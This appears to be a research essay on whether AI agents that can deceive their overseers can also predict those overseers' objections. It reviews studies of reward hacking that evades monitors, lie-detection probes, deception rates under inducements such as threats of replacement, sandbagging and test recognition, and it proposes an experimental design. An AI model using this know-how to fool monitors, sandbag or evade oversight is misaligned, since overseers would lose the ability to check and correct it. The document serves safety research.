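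Experiments that compare a predicted score with a judge's score for the same answer can't detect a change in the judge's taste over time, because they cover only one moment. If a developer's taste changes over a year, it matters whether the agent is predicting the verdict they would have given at the start or the one they would give now. A year ago, the developer might have objected strongly to the change in their own taste, even if they are happy with it today.

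The commenter who recommended pessimism also proposed that, in such cases, the agent should aim for what people would have wanted if they knew what it knows and it had not intentionally altered them. The commenter admits that "intentionally" is hard to define, since an AI's mere presence changes people somewhat. People also sometimes ask for help changing themselves, for instance to stick to a diet. Christiano wants AI systems to help people clarify their preferences, which a ban on all influence would prevent.

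In a practical version, the agent would describe the influence before exerting it. Most developers could say whether they mind reports that always put speed first. But the agent would have to recognise that a slight habit of emphasis is worth asking about, and it would learn very little about that from its record of approved and rejected changes.

### Actions nobody can evaluate

Suppose an agent rewrites a program in a way that no engineer at the company can follow. The developer approves it because the tests pass, but this immediate verdict may be wrong. Nobody has given an informed verdict on a change like this, because nobody has understood one. The agent therefore has to extrapolate from verdicts on simpler changes. A human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe, fits those verdicts as well as a predictor that uses the truth.

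Zhou's experiments make a small-scale comparison, using a weak judge in place of the person and an answer key that the judge never sees. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to work the problem out again, so the instruction hardly helped. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing a finished answer swayed it.

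In the benchmark case, the equivalent would be timing the program on fresh inputs before reading the agent's report. The developer may have been able to find out the truth all along, as Zhou's judge was.

Whether writing an answer first helps a judge depends on how well the judge can solve the problem itself. On the harder programming problems, it reduced the gap between approval and true success from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A developer who can't follow the rewritten program is in the smaller judge's position. The developer can still test what the program does, but tests only cover the harms that somebody thought to look for.

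### Adversarial training of the predictor

Christiano proposes adversarial training as a remedy for unreliable predictions. In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose testers find 4 of the 5 objectionable plans that the predictor missed, and training corrects those 4 mistakes. If objectionable plans score 2 standard deviations higher on average, the chance that the agent chooses one falls from 17% to about 4%. But if the agent later searches 50,000 plans, the predictor will again miss about 5 objectionable ones, and the chance rises to about 8%. Testers therefore have to search at least as hard as the agent does, unless correcting some mistakes also corrects others that nobody found.

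In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems that it could cheat on by replacing the tests, and penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating. Monitors that were accurate before training often failed during it. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes held up better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn. One real monitor, a language model, was more likely to miss a cheat that came with an explanation or a printed message that all tests had passed.

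Their closest equivalent to adversarial training was a probe of the model's activations, trained on cheating from earlier runs. It suppressed cheating both when they repeated those runs and in new ones. In the new runs, though, the model also learned to partly evade the probe, as its activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's score. This didn't happen in the repeats. The experiment tested only one round of correction on a known loophole in a small model, and repeated rounds might do better.

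More capable monitors also lost less accuracy during training, although they had looked no better beforehand. This somewhat supports Christiano's hope that prediction becomes more reliable as systems improve. It also means that a test on ordinary examples may be a poor guide to how well a predictor will perform once something is searching for its mistakes.

Christiano grants that if an agent has to learn corrigible reasoning, that reasoning can fail in unfamiliar situations like anything else it learns, so corrigibility doesn't protect against this kind of failure. Adversarial training also needs someone to label the examples. For the cache and the file of sample results, a developer can look at all three changes together and object. If a developer's taste has slowly changed, testers would first have to decide whether to label by the developer's judgment last year or now. For a program that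 nobody understands, testers have only the immediate verdict, and training on it could teach the predictor to approve the program.

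## How prediction and deception change with capability

Christiano expected agents to fail less often at predicting their overseer as they became smarter. In that form the claim is hard to refute, because most skills improve with capability, and an agent could keep getting better at prediction without ever becoming good enough. For safety, it matters more whether a system that is capable of deceiving its overseers can already predict that they would object.

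A version that could turn out to be false is that at every level of capability at which a system can plan a deception that works, it can also predict the informed objection to it. Let F be the share of a system's attempted deceptions that fool its overseers. Let P be the share of those successful deceptions for which the system, given a description of the plan, correctly predicts that an informed overseer would object. With arbitrary thresholds, the claim is

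if F ≥ 10%, then P ≥ 95%

A single model with F at 30% and P at 70% would refute the claim. The model must also predict approval for most harmless plans, or it could pass by expecting objections to everything. Deception could improve much faster than prediction without refuting the claim, as long as prediction was already good enough.

### Three ways the abilities could develop

The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives F, then P:

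| Pattern | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction comes first | 1%, 90% | 20%, 97% | 60%, 99% |
| Both rise together | 1%, 30% | 20%, 70% | 60%, 97% |
| Prediction falls behind | 1%, 90% | 20%, 97% | 60%, 60% |

If AI systems learn to predict their overseers' judgments before they learn to deceive, the claim holds at every level of capability. If the two abilities develop together, the claim may not hold for moderately capable systems, which deceive people fairly often and fail to predict many of their overseers' objections. It holds again for more capable systems.

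The worst case is that prediction falls behind deception as capability grows, because weak and moderately capable systems would give no warning of it. Their results would be the same as if prediction came first. Christiano hoped that plenty of evidence would arrive before the stakes were high, but in this case the early evidence would be misleading.

As a system becomes more capable, its predictions of its overseers' judgments can become less accurate even if none of its abilities decline, because its plans can change. Any developer who learned that a moderately capable agent had stored a benchmark's answers could say whether they minded. A stronger agent might produce more code rewrites that no engineer can follow, so it would have few informed judgments to learn from.

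No published study appears to have measured F and P in the same models on the same plans. Existing experiments measure one of them or something related, such as whether a model's activations reveal that it is lying.

### Lie detectors on 31 models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether lies are easier to detect in more capable models. The researchers studied 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, ranked by an index of general capability. They used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then added prompts that encouraged the model either to be honest or to lie, for reasons such as pressure, role-play or a direct order.

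They compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the model's chain of thought and its answer, but not the prompt that told it to lie.
- The Apollo probe read the model's activations during the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe read the activations at the point where the model said yes or no to a follow-up question about whether it had just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions about other things.

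All four were more accurate on more capable models. The rank correlation between accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

The researchers then trained 13 model organisms to hide something. One acted as if it knew that the user was a woman. When the user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it wrote "allée", the feminine form. When the user asked whether it thought they were male or female, its chain of thought acknowledged that it knew, but its answer denied it. On these models, three of the detectors did much worse. Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5:

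| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge still scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where the hidden belief was visible in the chain of thought, which the judge reads.

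The detectors scored low because they missed information the trained models still had. In their reasoning, the models stated the hidden belief and then decided to deny it. They had trained on similar reasoning and might have been repeating it, but the belief also affected tasks unlike those in training. The version built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on its belief about the user's gender in 78% of new situations where this could matter.

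Some of the drop came from the detectors' thresholds. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold set in advance, whereas AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the answers. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, even though its threshold no longer separated them.

Improvement with capability is also weaker evidence about the models' knowledge than it seems. Cooney and colleagues measured it only on prompted lies, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model prompted to lie may just be playing a deceptive character, without intending to make anyone believe anything. A detector could do well by picking up on the fact that the model is following an instruction to lie. Even a perfect detector would show only that the model knows its statement is false. To predict an objection, the model would also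 have to know what the listener believes and whether they would mind.

Other probes may do better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and deception that models don't put into words. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor, which could make such probes more important.

### Deception rates in more capable models

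How often a model deceives is easier to measure than what it could have predicted. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. One version was routine and neutral, and the other added an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting instruction. The agents had the relevant facts in both versions. For instance, if a tool reported that a file didn't exist, an agent that claimed to have downloaded it was misrepresenting information it had.

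The table shows how the deception rate changed when the researchers added an inducement, for a cheaper and a more capable model from each of two companies:

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |

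When given an inducement, Claude Opus 5 deceived about half as often as Haiku in tool use but more than twice as often in coding. The DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern in coding. Across all nine models, higher scores on a related capability benchmark generally went with less induced deception in tool use and slightly more in coding. In long tasks, most rates were too close to 100% for capability to make much visible difference.

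These rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows something about a deadly room that the others don't. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other agents in 6% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 100%. But in DecepEval's long tasks with an inducement, Terra's rate was 85%, slightly higher than Opus 5's. Deception could therefore appear to rise or fall with capability, depending on the test.

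The models weren't asked in either benchmark whether anyone would object, but one DecepEval experiment provides some indirect evidence about whether they could tell. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tool-use tasks when the only inducement was a reward. When the researchers also added pressure, a conflicting instruction and weak checking, deception fell to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%, often with a safety warning. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra inducements made the deceptive purpose more obvious. If so, the model could recognise an objectionable request and act on that, but often didn't when the request looked like ordinary work. The researchers tested only one model and one order of adding the inducements.

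### Games where models lie to each other

Games with hidden roles can measure both how well a model lies and how well it detects lies. In Among Us, a few impostors try to kill the other players, called crewmates, without being identified. The players meet to discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had 18 models play 2,054 text-based games and rated each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. They used Elo ratings, as in chess. An impostor with rating Rᵢ, playing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, has an expected score of

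E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − Rᵢ)/400))

and its rating then changes by 32 · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Leading models trained to reason had much higher impostor ratings than the others, but smaller models without that training were about as good at being crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress at the frontier was improving deception more than detection.

The weakness of this measure is that it counts wins. An impostor rated equal to its opponents gains 16 points for winning, whether it talked its way out of suspicion or killed everyone quickly and hardly spoke. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measured beliefs instead. Over 8,718 games with 21 models, crewmates estimated the probability that each player was an impostor before and after each meeting. A successful deception should lower the crewmates' suspicion of the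 impostor.

When models played against copies of themselves, average suspicion of the impostor rose during meetings for all 21 models, by between 0.5 and 16.7 percentage points. When different models played each other, a model's win-based rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its effect on suspicion (0.22, which could be chance) and more strongly with its ability to kill and survive (0.47). Its rating as a crewmate correlated with the accuracy of its beliefs (0.81).

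Among open-weight models playing copies of themselves, the larger ones were better detectors but no better at reducing suspicion:

| Parameters | Accuracy of crewmates' beliefs (maximum 1) | Average rise in suspicion of the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion | 0.797 | 5.0 points |
| 8 billion | 0.788 | 3.1 points |
| 26–70 billion | 0.831 | 9.9 points |

Mirakhor concludes that greater capacity improves detection but not deception, the reverse of the earlier finding from the same game. The table alone can't establish this, because larger impostors also faced larger crewmates. Games between different models are a fairer test, and in those games detection also improved with size while deception didn't.

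The deception measure counts a lie as a failure if suspicion of the impostor rises, even if the lie kept it from rising further. If a witness reports seeing the killing, suspicion will rise however well the impostor lies, but a good lie might limit the rise to 5 points when silence would have led to 20. The results show that these impostors seldom cleared themselves, but their lies may still have kept suspicion lower than silence would have.

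A smaller game gives a third answer. In the version of Mafia that Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, designed, a mafioso and a detective who knows the mafioso's identity each try to persuade a villager. Costa and Vicente found that a short formula predicts p, the chance that the mafioso wins:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v · (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If m is larger than d by 1, the mafioso wins 73% of the time when v is 1 and 88% when v is 2, so a more responsive villager does worse when the mafioso is more convincing than the detective. Among the ten models, larger ones weren't consistently more skilled. As a villager, the cheap Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so 50.6% of the time, about the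 same as guessing.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) is also guided by the hypothesis that deception improves faster than detection. The researchers ran 100 games of Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia. After each statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged it. Players caught 48% of the deceptive statements, and 72% of the statements they flagged were deceptive, which the researchers describe as moderate detection.

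The players may not have been detecting deception at all. Speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive, so a player who flagged statements at random would have been right almost as often. The labels are also odd, since ordinary villagers called about 71% of their own statements deceptive, compared with 76% for the werewolves. Elsewhere, the paper says werewolves deceived in only 31% of turns, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The experiment also can't test the hypothesis about growth, because it doesn't compare models of different capability.

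### A stranger's lie and one's own plan

Detecting a lie in these games is harder than judging one's own plan, because the detector doesn't know the truth. Suppose a crewmate finds a body, and two players each claim to have been in another room. If both stories fit everything the crewmate has seen, the best possible estimate is 50% for each player, however well the crewmate understands people. The impostor already knows who did it, so if someone described the impostor's plan to it and asked whether the crewmates were being misled, it wouldn't have to work out who the killer was.

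So a model could detect others' deceptions no better than chance and still judge its own almost perfectly. A good detector could also judge itself poorly, since Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own actions too leniently. We therefore can't confirm or refute the scaling claim by checking for a gap between deception and detection in a game.

The games also leave out the objection, because people who play Among Us, like poker players, expect to be lied to.

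A more relevant test is to ask models about false answers they have just given. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) asked three open-weight models how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. For deceptive answers, the models tended to report low belief in the answer but more confidence in defending it. The low belief persisted when a model saw only the question and its answer in a new chat. Low belief detected deception with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and 0.89 when it hadn't.

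In 78% of cases, people comparing two deceptive answers said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher defence rating. That rating is therefore some evidence of the immediate verdict, while the belief rating contains a fact that an informed verdict would depend on. These models had at least some of the information needed to predict both verdicts on the same answer, although nobody asked them to predict a reader's reaction.

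The exception was a group of models trained to answer falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as an informal greeting. Some reported high belief in their false answers. The training may have changed their beliefs, or it may have taught them an automatic response that also affected their reports. In either case, asking these models about their answers would not have revealed that the answers were false.

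### Size, reasoning and reinforcement learning

More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in several ways. Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4 could carry out deceptions that an earlier GPT-3 model failed at even in simple scenarios, but they say it is unclear whether size, data or training methods explain the difference. Shkolnikov adds that better performance on deception tasks isn't evidence that the model itself developed the aim of deceiving, since the prompt may supply that aim.

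Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (*Caught in the Act*, 2025) come closer to separating the effect of model size from that of reasoning training. They had models from one family argue for right and wrong answers to questions, then trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish the two kinds of argument. The probes did no better than chance on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached about 80% accuracy on one with 7 billion and about 90% on a version of the 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in reasoning. Larger models were also better at arguing for wrong answers when told to. Another model judged 66.5% of the smallest model's attempts to be deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

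In this model family, larger models were better at writing deceptive arguments and showed stronger internal signs of doing so. This resembles the pattern in which prediction and deception improve together, but a probe's success shows what researchers can read from a model, not what the model would predict about an objection. Larger models were also better at predicting their own grades in Ashley and colleagues' experiment.

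Mirakhor's games include three models that played both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy of crewmates' beliefs | With reasoning | Rise in suspicion of the impostor | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 | 0.822 | 3.7 points | 5.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 | 0.856 | 7.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 3.4 points | 11.6 points |

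Reasoning made all three models better at detecting impostors. Their own impostors also drew more suspicion, most likely because the crewmates they played against were copies that could reason too and had become better at spotting them. Reasoning doesn't improve every kind of prediction, since GPT-5 and o1 predicted behaviour in SimpleToM no better than some models without reasoning training.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso attribute the stronger impostors in their games to reinforcement learning, but the models they compared also differed in size, age and how much they reasoned. Comparing one model before and after training isolates the effect better. OpenAI's study of metagaming did this and found that, as training went on, o3 reasoned more about how it was being graded.

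Reinforcement learning can also make deception more common. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) examined agents whose raters didn't see everything they did. Before reinforcement learning, the agents sometimes deceived the raters in two of the three tasks. After training that rewarded task success, they deceived them nearly 100% of the time in all three. The paper's own training method, designed for raters with a limited view, brought the rate close to zero without reducing task success.

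This is one way prediction could fall behind, because the raters' scores would include almost no informed judgments of the actions that training had made more common.

Training can improve detection just as quickly. *AVCORP* (2026) scored models on identifying the two secretly evil players in a game. The score, F1, combines the share of accusations that were correct with the share of evil players found. The small model Qwen3-8B scored between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on the prompt. Training it on examples and then with reinforcement learning raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.79, higher than the 0.55 to 0.70 scored by leading models without this training.

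The choice of reward also mattered there. One version of the trained model found 91% of the evil players by accusing about three people per round, though only two were evil. Another version accused about two and had the higher overall score. The model had the same number of parameters throughout, so the order in which these abilities appear may depend as much on what developers reward as on how capable their models are.

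## How to test for the ability

To test whether models that can deceive their overseers can also predict the overseers' objections, researchers need to measure how often a model's attempted deceptions succeed (F) and how many of the resulting objections it predicts (P), using the same models and plans for both. Published studies already provide methods for most of the steps.

### Scenarios from real work

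The scenarios should look like ordinary work, because a model may behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) take the record of a real session between a developer and a coding agent and cut it off partway through. Another model then continues the session by simulating the developer and the computer's responses, while the agent under test does the work. A short instruction steers the session towards a chosen situation. In one, the agent's login fails when it tries to publish code, and a colleague's working login details are in a nearby file.

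A judge model compared these continuations with other real sessions and picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. In 900 runs, no agent said it was in a test, though five voiced some suspicion.

To test how well agents predict judgments about storing a benchmark's answers, researchers could take a session in which a developer complains about a slow program, cut it off just after the complaint, and have a simulated developer supply a benchmark with fixed inputs. Some agents would store the answers to those inputs and others would find a faster algorithm, and the experiment needs examples of both. Researchers could also stop some runs before the agent acts and have it predict how its overseer would judge something it might do.

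The test's instructions shouldn't say which actions the overseer would object to, because the test would then measure whether an agent obeys a written rule rather than whether it can predict an objection. When Lim and Neo added a written ban on bypassing file protections, two of the three models stopped doing it entirely, while Kimi K3 continued.

The hidden facts shouldn't always count against the agent. In SimpleToM, each type of question always had the same right answer, so a model could score well just by favoring that answer. Each scenario should therefore have a second version in which one fact changes the verdict. For example, the program will run on new inputs in one version, while in the other the developer has mentioned that it will only ever run on the current ones.

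### Two verdicts on every action

The overseers should be developers who do this kind of work. Each developer first sees what they would see in practice, such as the agent's report and the test results. They write down how fast they expect the program to run on new inputs and whether they object to what the agent did. This is the immediate verdict. They then receive the remaining facts and judge again, which gives the informed verdict.

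*RLHS* (2025) collected ratings in this way in a simulated shop. People chose among products with hidden features, rated their satisfaction right after deciding, and rated it again once they knew more. People may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so a second group of overseers should see all the facts from the start, to check whether their verdicts match the first group's later ratings.

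Approvals from everyday work are a poor substitute for overseers' actual judgments, because people may click "approve" without judging the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review.

The wording of the facts can also affect the verdict, since overseers may judge "cached the results" differently from "cheated on the benchmark". Someone who hasn't seen the models' predictions should write a neutral summary, and overseers should be able to open the code and logs themselves.

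### What the models predict

Each model gives a probability that the overseer will object when they first see the action, and another that they will object once they know everything. It gives both estimates before acting and again afterwards. Asking for these estimates could change what the model does next, so researchers should ask in a copy of the conversation and let the original continue without the question. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* similarly keeps the observer's questions and answers out of the assistant's view.

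Models should also predict the verdicts on each other's actions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows why this comparison is needed. In the study, 12 models predicted their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disputed it. When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with what they did. The correlation was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when other models' predictions about themselves were used. The predictions therefore captured something about how AI systems behave, but little that was specific to each model, and leading models were not clearly better at predicting themselves.

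A similar result for verdicts wouldn't count against Christiano's claim, which requires accurate predictions but not self-knowledge. It would suggest that a developer could use a different model for the checking. A bias in self-reports would be more worrying. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

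Researchers should also vary how the action is described. The model could judge it from its own summary, from the neutral summary and from the raw code. If it predicts an objection from the neutral summary but not from its own summary ("caches results for repeated inputs"), the problem is how it describes its actions. Researchers should also ask the model what the developer will believe. They should ask in a separate chat, because in SimpleToM just seeing a question about someone's knowledge improved later answers.

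### Deception on the same scenarios

To measure F, researchers ask each model to write a report that will leave a judge with a specified false belief, such as that the program will be 12 times faster on new inputs. The test runs in a sandbox, an environment where the agent can't affect anything outside it. The judges are similar to the overseers and have agreed to take part in a study where some reports may mislead them.

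A judge may be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the report, so a separate group of judges should read an honest report on the same program. If 40% of judges believe the false figure after the misleading report and 15% believe it after the honest one, the deception accounts for about 25 percentage points. Testers should count refusals separately, because a model that declines to deceive may still be able to.

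In a new chat, the model then reads a neutral description of each plan that worked and predicts whether an informed overseer would object. Its correct predictions give P. Every model should also judge the same set of plans. Otherwise a stronger model might have a lower P only because its own plans were harder to judge.

The models tested should range from small ones to the best available. They should include several saved versions from a single training run, because these differ in fewer ways than separate products do. To find out whether the predictions affect behaviour, researchers could also train two copies of a model on opposite beliefs about what the grader wants.

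### Scoring the predictions

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Each prediction can be scored as (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of an objection and o is 1 if the overseer objects and 0 if not. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the developer will object to the stored answers. If the developer objects, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the developer doesn't object, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

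Some studies subtract the squared error from 1 so that higher is better, which can make a poor forecast look fairly good. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model predicted that it would answer a question correctly 60% of the time, but it was wrong in all five attempts. Its score was 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.75.

An average score can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose overseers object to 100 of 1,000 plans. A model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time but misses every objection. Another model misses 5 objections and wrongly predicts objections to 90 of the 900 acceptable plans, so it is right 90.5% of the time. The two are almost equally accurate, but only the second could help stop plans that overseers would reject. Researchers should therefore report the share of objections missed (100%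 for the first model and 5% for the second) separately from the share of acceptable plans wrongly flagged (0% and 10%).

Disagreement among overseers limits how well any model can predict their judgments. If one overseer matches the majority 90% of the time, a model that predicts the majority perfectly will be right about that overseer 90% of the time.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) cites a large 2023 comparison in which human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time. If people depart from the majority independently of each other, 81% agreement between pairs means that each person matches the majority about 89% of the time. So GPT-4 could agree with people more often than they agreed with each other and still fall short of the 89% ceiling, which a system would reach by always predicting the majority's judgment.

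The same limit applies to the Brier score. If 7 of 10 overseers object to a plan, the best single prediction is a 70% chance of objection, and its average score over the ten is 0.21, not a perfect 0. Researchers should have several overseers judge each action so that they can estimate this limit, and should publish it beside the models' scores.

### How many cases

Suppose one model predicts verdicts with 90% accuracy and another with 85%. A small study could easily miss the difference or get the order wrong. The usual standard is a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). If each model judges different cases, the number needed per model is

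n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.85, this gives just over 680, so about 690 cases per group leaves a small margin.

Fewer are needed if both models judge the same cases, since some cases are hard for every model and pairing removes that source of variation. The bracket then becomes

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

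where ρ is the correlation between the models' successes. If ρ is 0.5, about 350 shared cases are enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15 on a public leaderboard. Kotawala also warns of a common shortcut, which multiplies the per-group figure from certain calculators by 1 − ρ. It gives about half the right number, or 170 cases in this example.

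Similar cases provide less information than independent ones, so a test that uses them needs more cases. If researchers write ten variants of each scenario and the results within a set have a correlation of 0.1, they need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases, or about 1,300 per group instead of 690. Comparing many models also produces false positives. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and about three of those would differ significantly by chance even if all the models were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends analysing all the models together and accounting for the shared questions, their grouping by topic and the number of comparisons.

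The claim that P is at least 95% whenever F is at least 10% is much easier to refute than to confirm. If a model predicted 70 of 100 objections, its true rate would plausibly be about 60–78%, far below 95%. But if a model's true rate were 98%, researchers would need about 250 successful deceptions for an 80% chance of showing that it was above 95%. With F at 10%, getting that many would take about 2,500 attempts.

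### Models that recognise the test

A capable model may recognise a test even when the scenario is realistic. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify records as coming from tests or real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

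Parts of the experiment can still work if the model recognizes that it is being tested. A question about whether an overseer would object already looks like a test, and if that makes the model try its best, its answer still shows what it can do. Recognition is a bigger problem when researchers want to know what the model would do unprompted.

Researchers can measure recognition on these scenarios by asking each model whether a session looks like a test or real work. Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well on one can do little better than chance on another. Asking about tests may make a model more suspicious of every session, so they use AUROC, which doesn't change if suspicion rises equally for tests and real sessions. Their method assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

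Searching the chain of thought for suspicion of being tested isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models it studied, regardless of what the models wrote.

Another way to check whether models already treat the prompts as tests is to tell them that they are being evaluated. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell sharply, which suggests that the models had not already been treating the prompts as tests. No change would have been ambiguous, because the models might already have been treating the prompts as tests or might behave the same whether or not they are being tested.

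### Deliberate underperformance and familiar items

A model that hid its skill at deception could make Christiano's claim look better supported than it is. If the model's measured F stayed below 10%, the claim would not apply to it, so even very poor predictions of objections would not count against the claim.

Sandbagging is difficult to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement after training is weak evidence of underperformance. The score after training is still a better estimate of what the model can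 do, so researchers should measure both F and P again after such training.

A score well below chance is suspicious, since a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently. But small models may underperform in other ways. When *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) told small models to do badly, they favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones.

Changing the stakes of a test may reveal whether a model is holding back. OpenAI told a model in one version of a test that a high score would block its deployment, and in another that a low score would. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly over training only when a high score would block deployment. If a model's F in the deception experiment depended on whether a high or low score led to deployment, the model would probably be holding back in one of the versions.

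Models may also have seen the scenarios, or descriptions of them, in training. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that knowledge about evaluations learned in training may make models behave more safely without mentioning a test. Researchers should take new scenarios from sessions recorded after the models' training data ends, and keep a private set that they use only once. The twin scenarios also help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised "stored answers are bad" will get the harmless twin wrong.

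### Questions that suggest an answer

The 'question "Would the developer object to this?" suggests that something is wrong. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models whether they had hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. A model like Llama might predict many objections correctly just because it tends to admit fault. Asking the same question about harmless actions would reveal this, because the model would often predict objections to those too.

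The form of the question can also bias a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing. A model with this bias would look too optimistic if asked whether the developer would object, and too pessimistic if asked whether the developer would approve.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten leading models on moral dilemmas while varying the wording, the order of the answers and their labels. Every model's answers were biased by at least one of the three. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards the word "no" and somewhat towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, seemed almost unbiased when Huang compared "approve" and "oppose" questions, but with neutral labels it leaned towards affirming whatever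 the question proposed.

Huang's remedy lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model record it. Models from two companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both recorded. Researchers could collect the verdict predictions this way, ask for the probability separately, and use both "object" and "approve" wordings. A person who doesn't know which model wrote an answer should check a sample of the recorded decisions.

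### Model organisms that don't believe their secret

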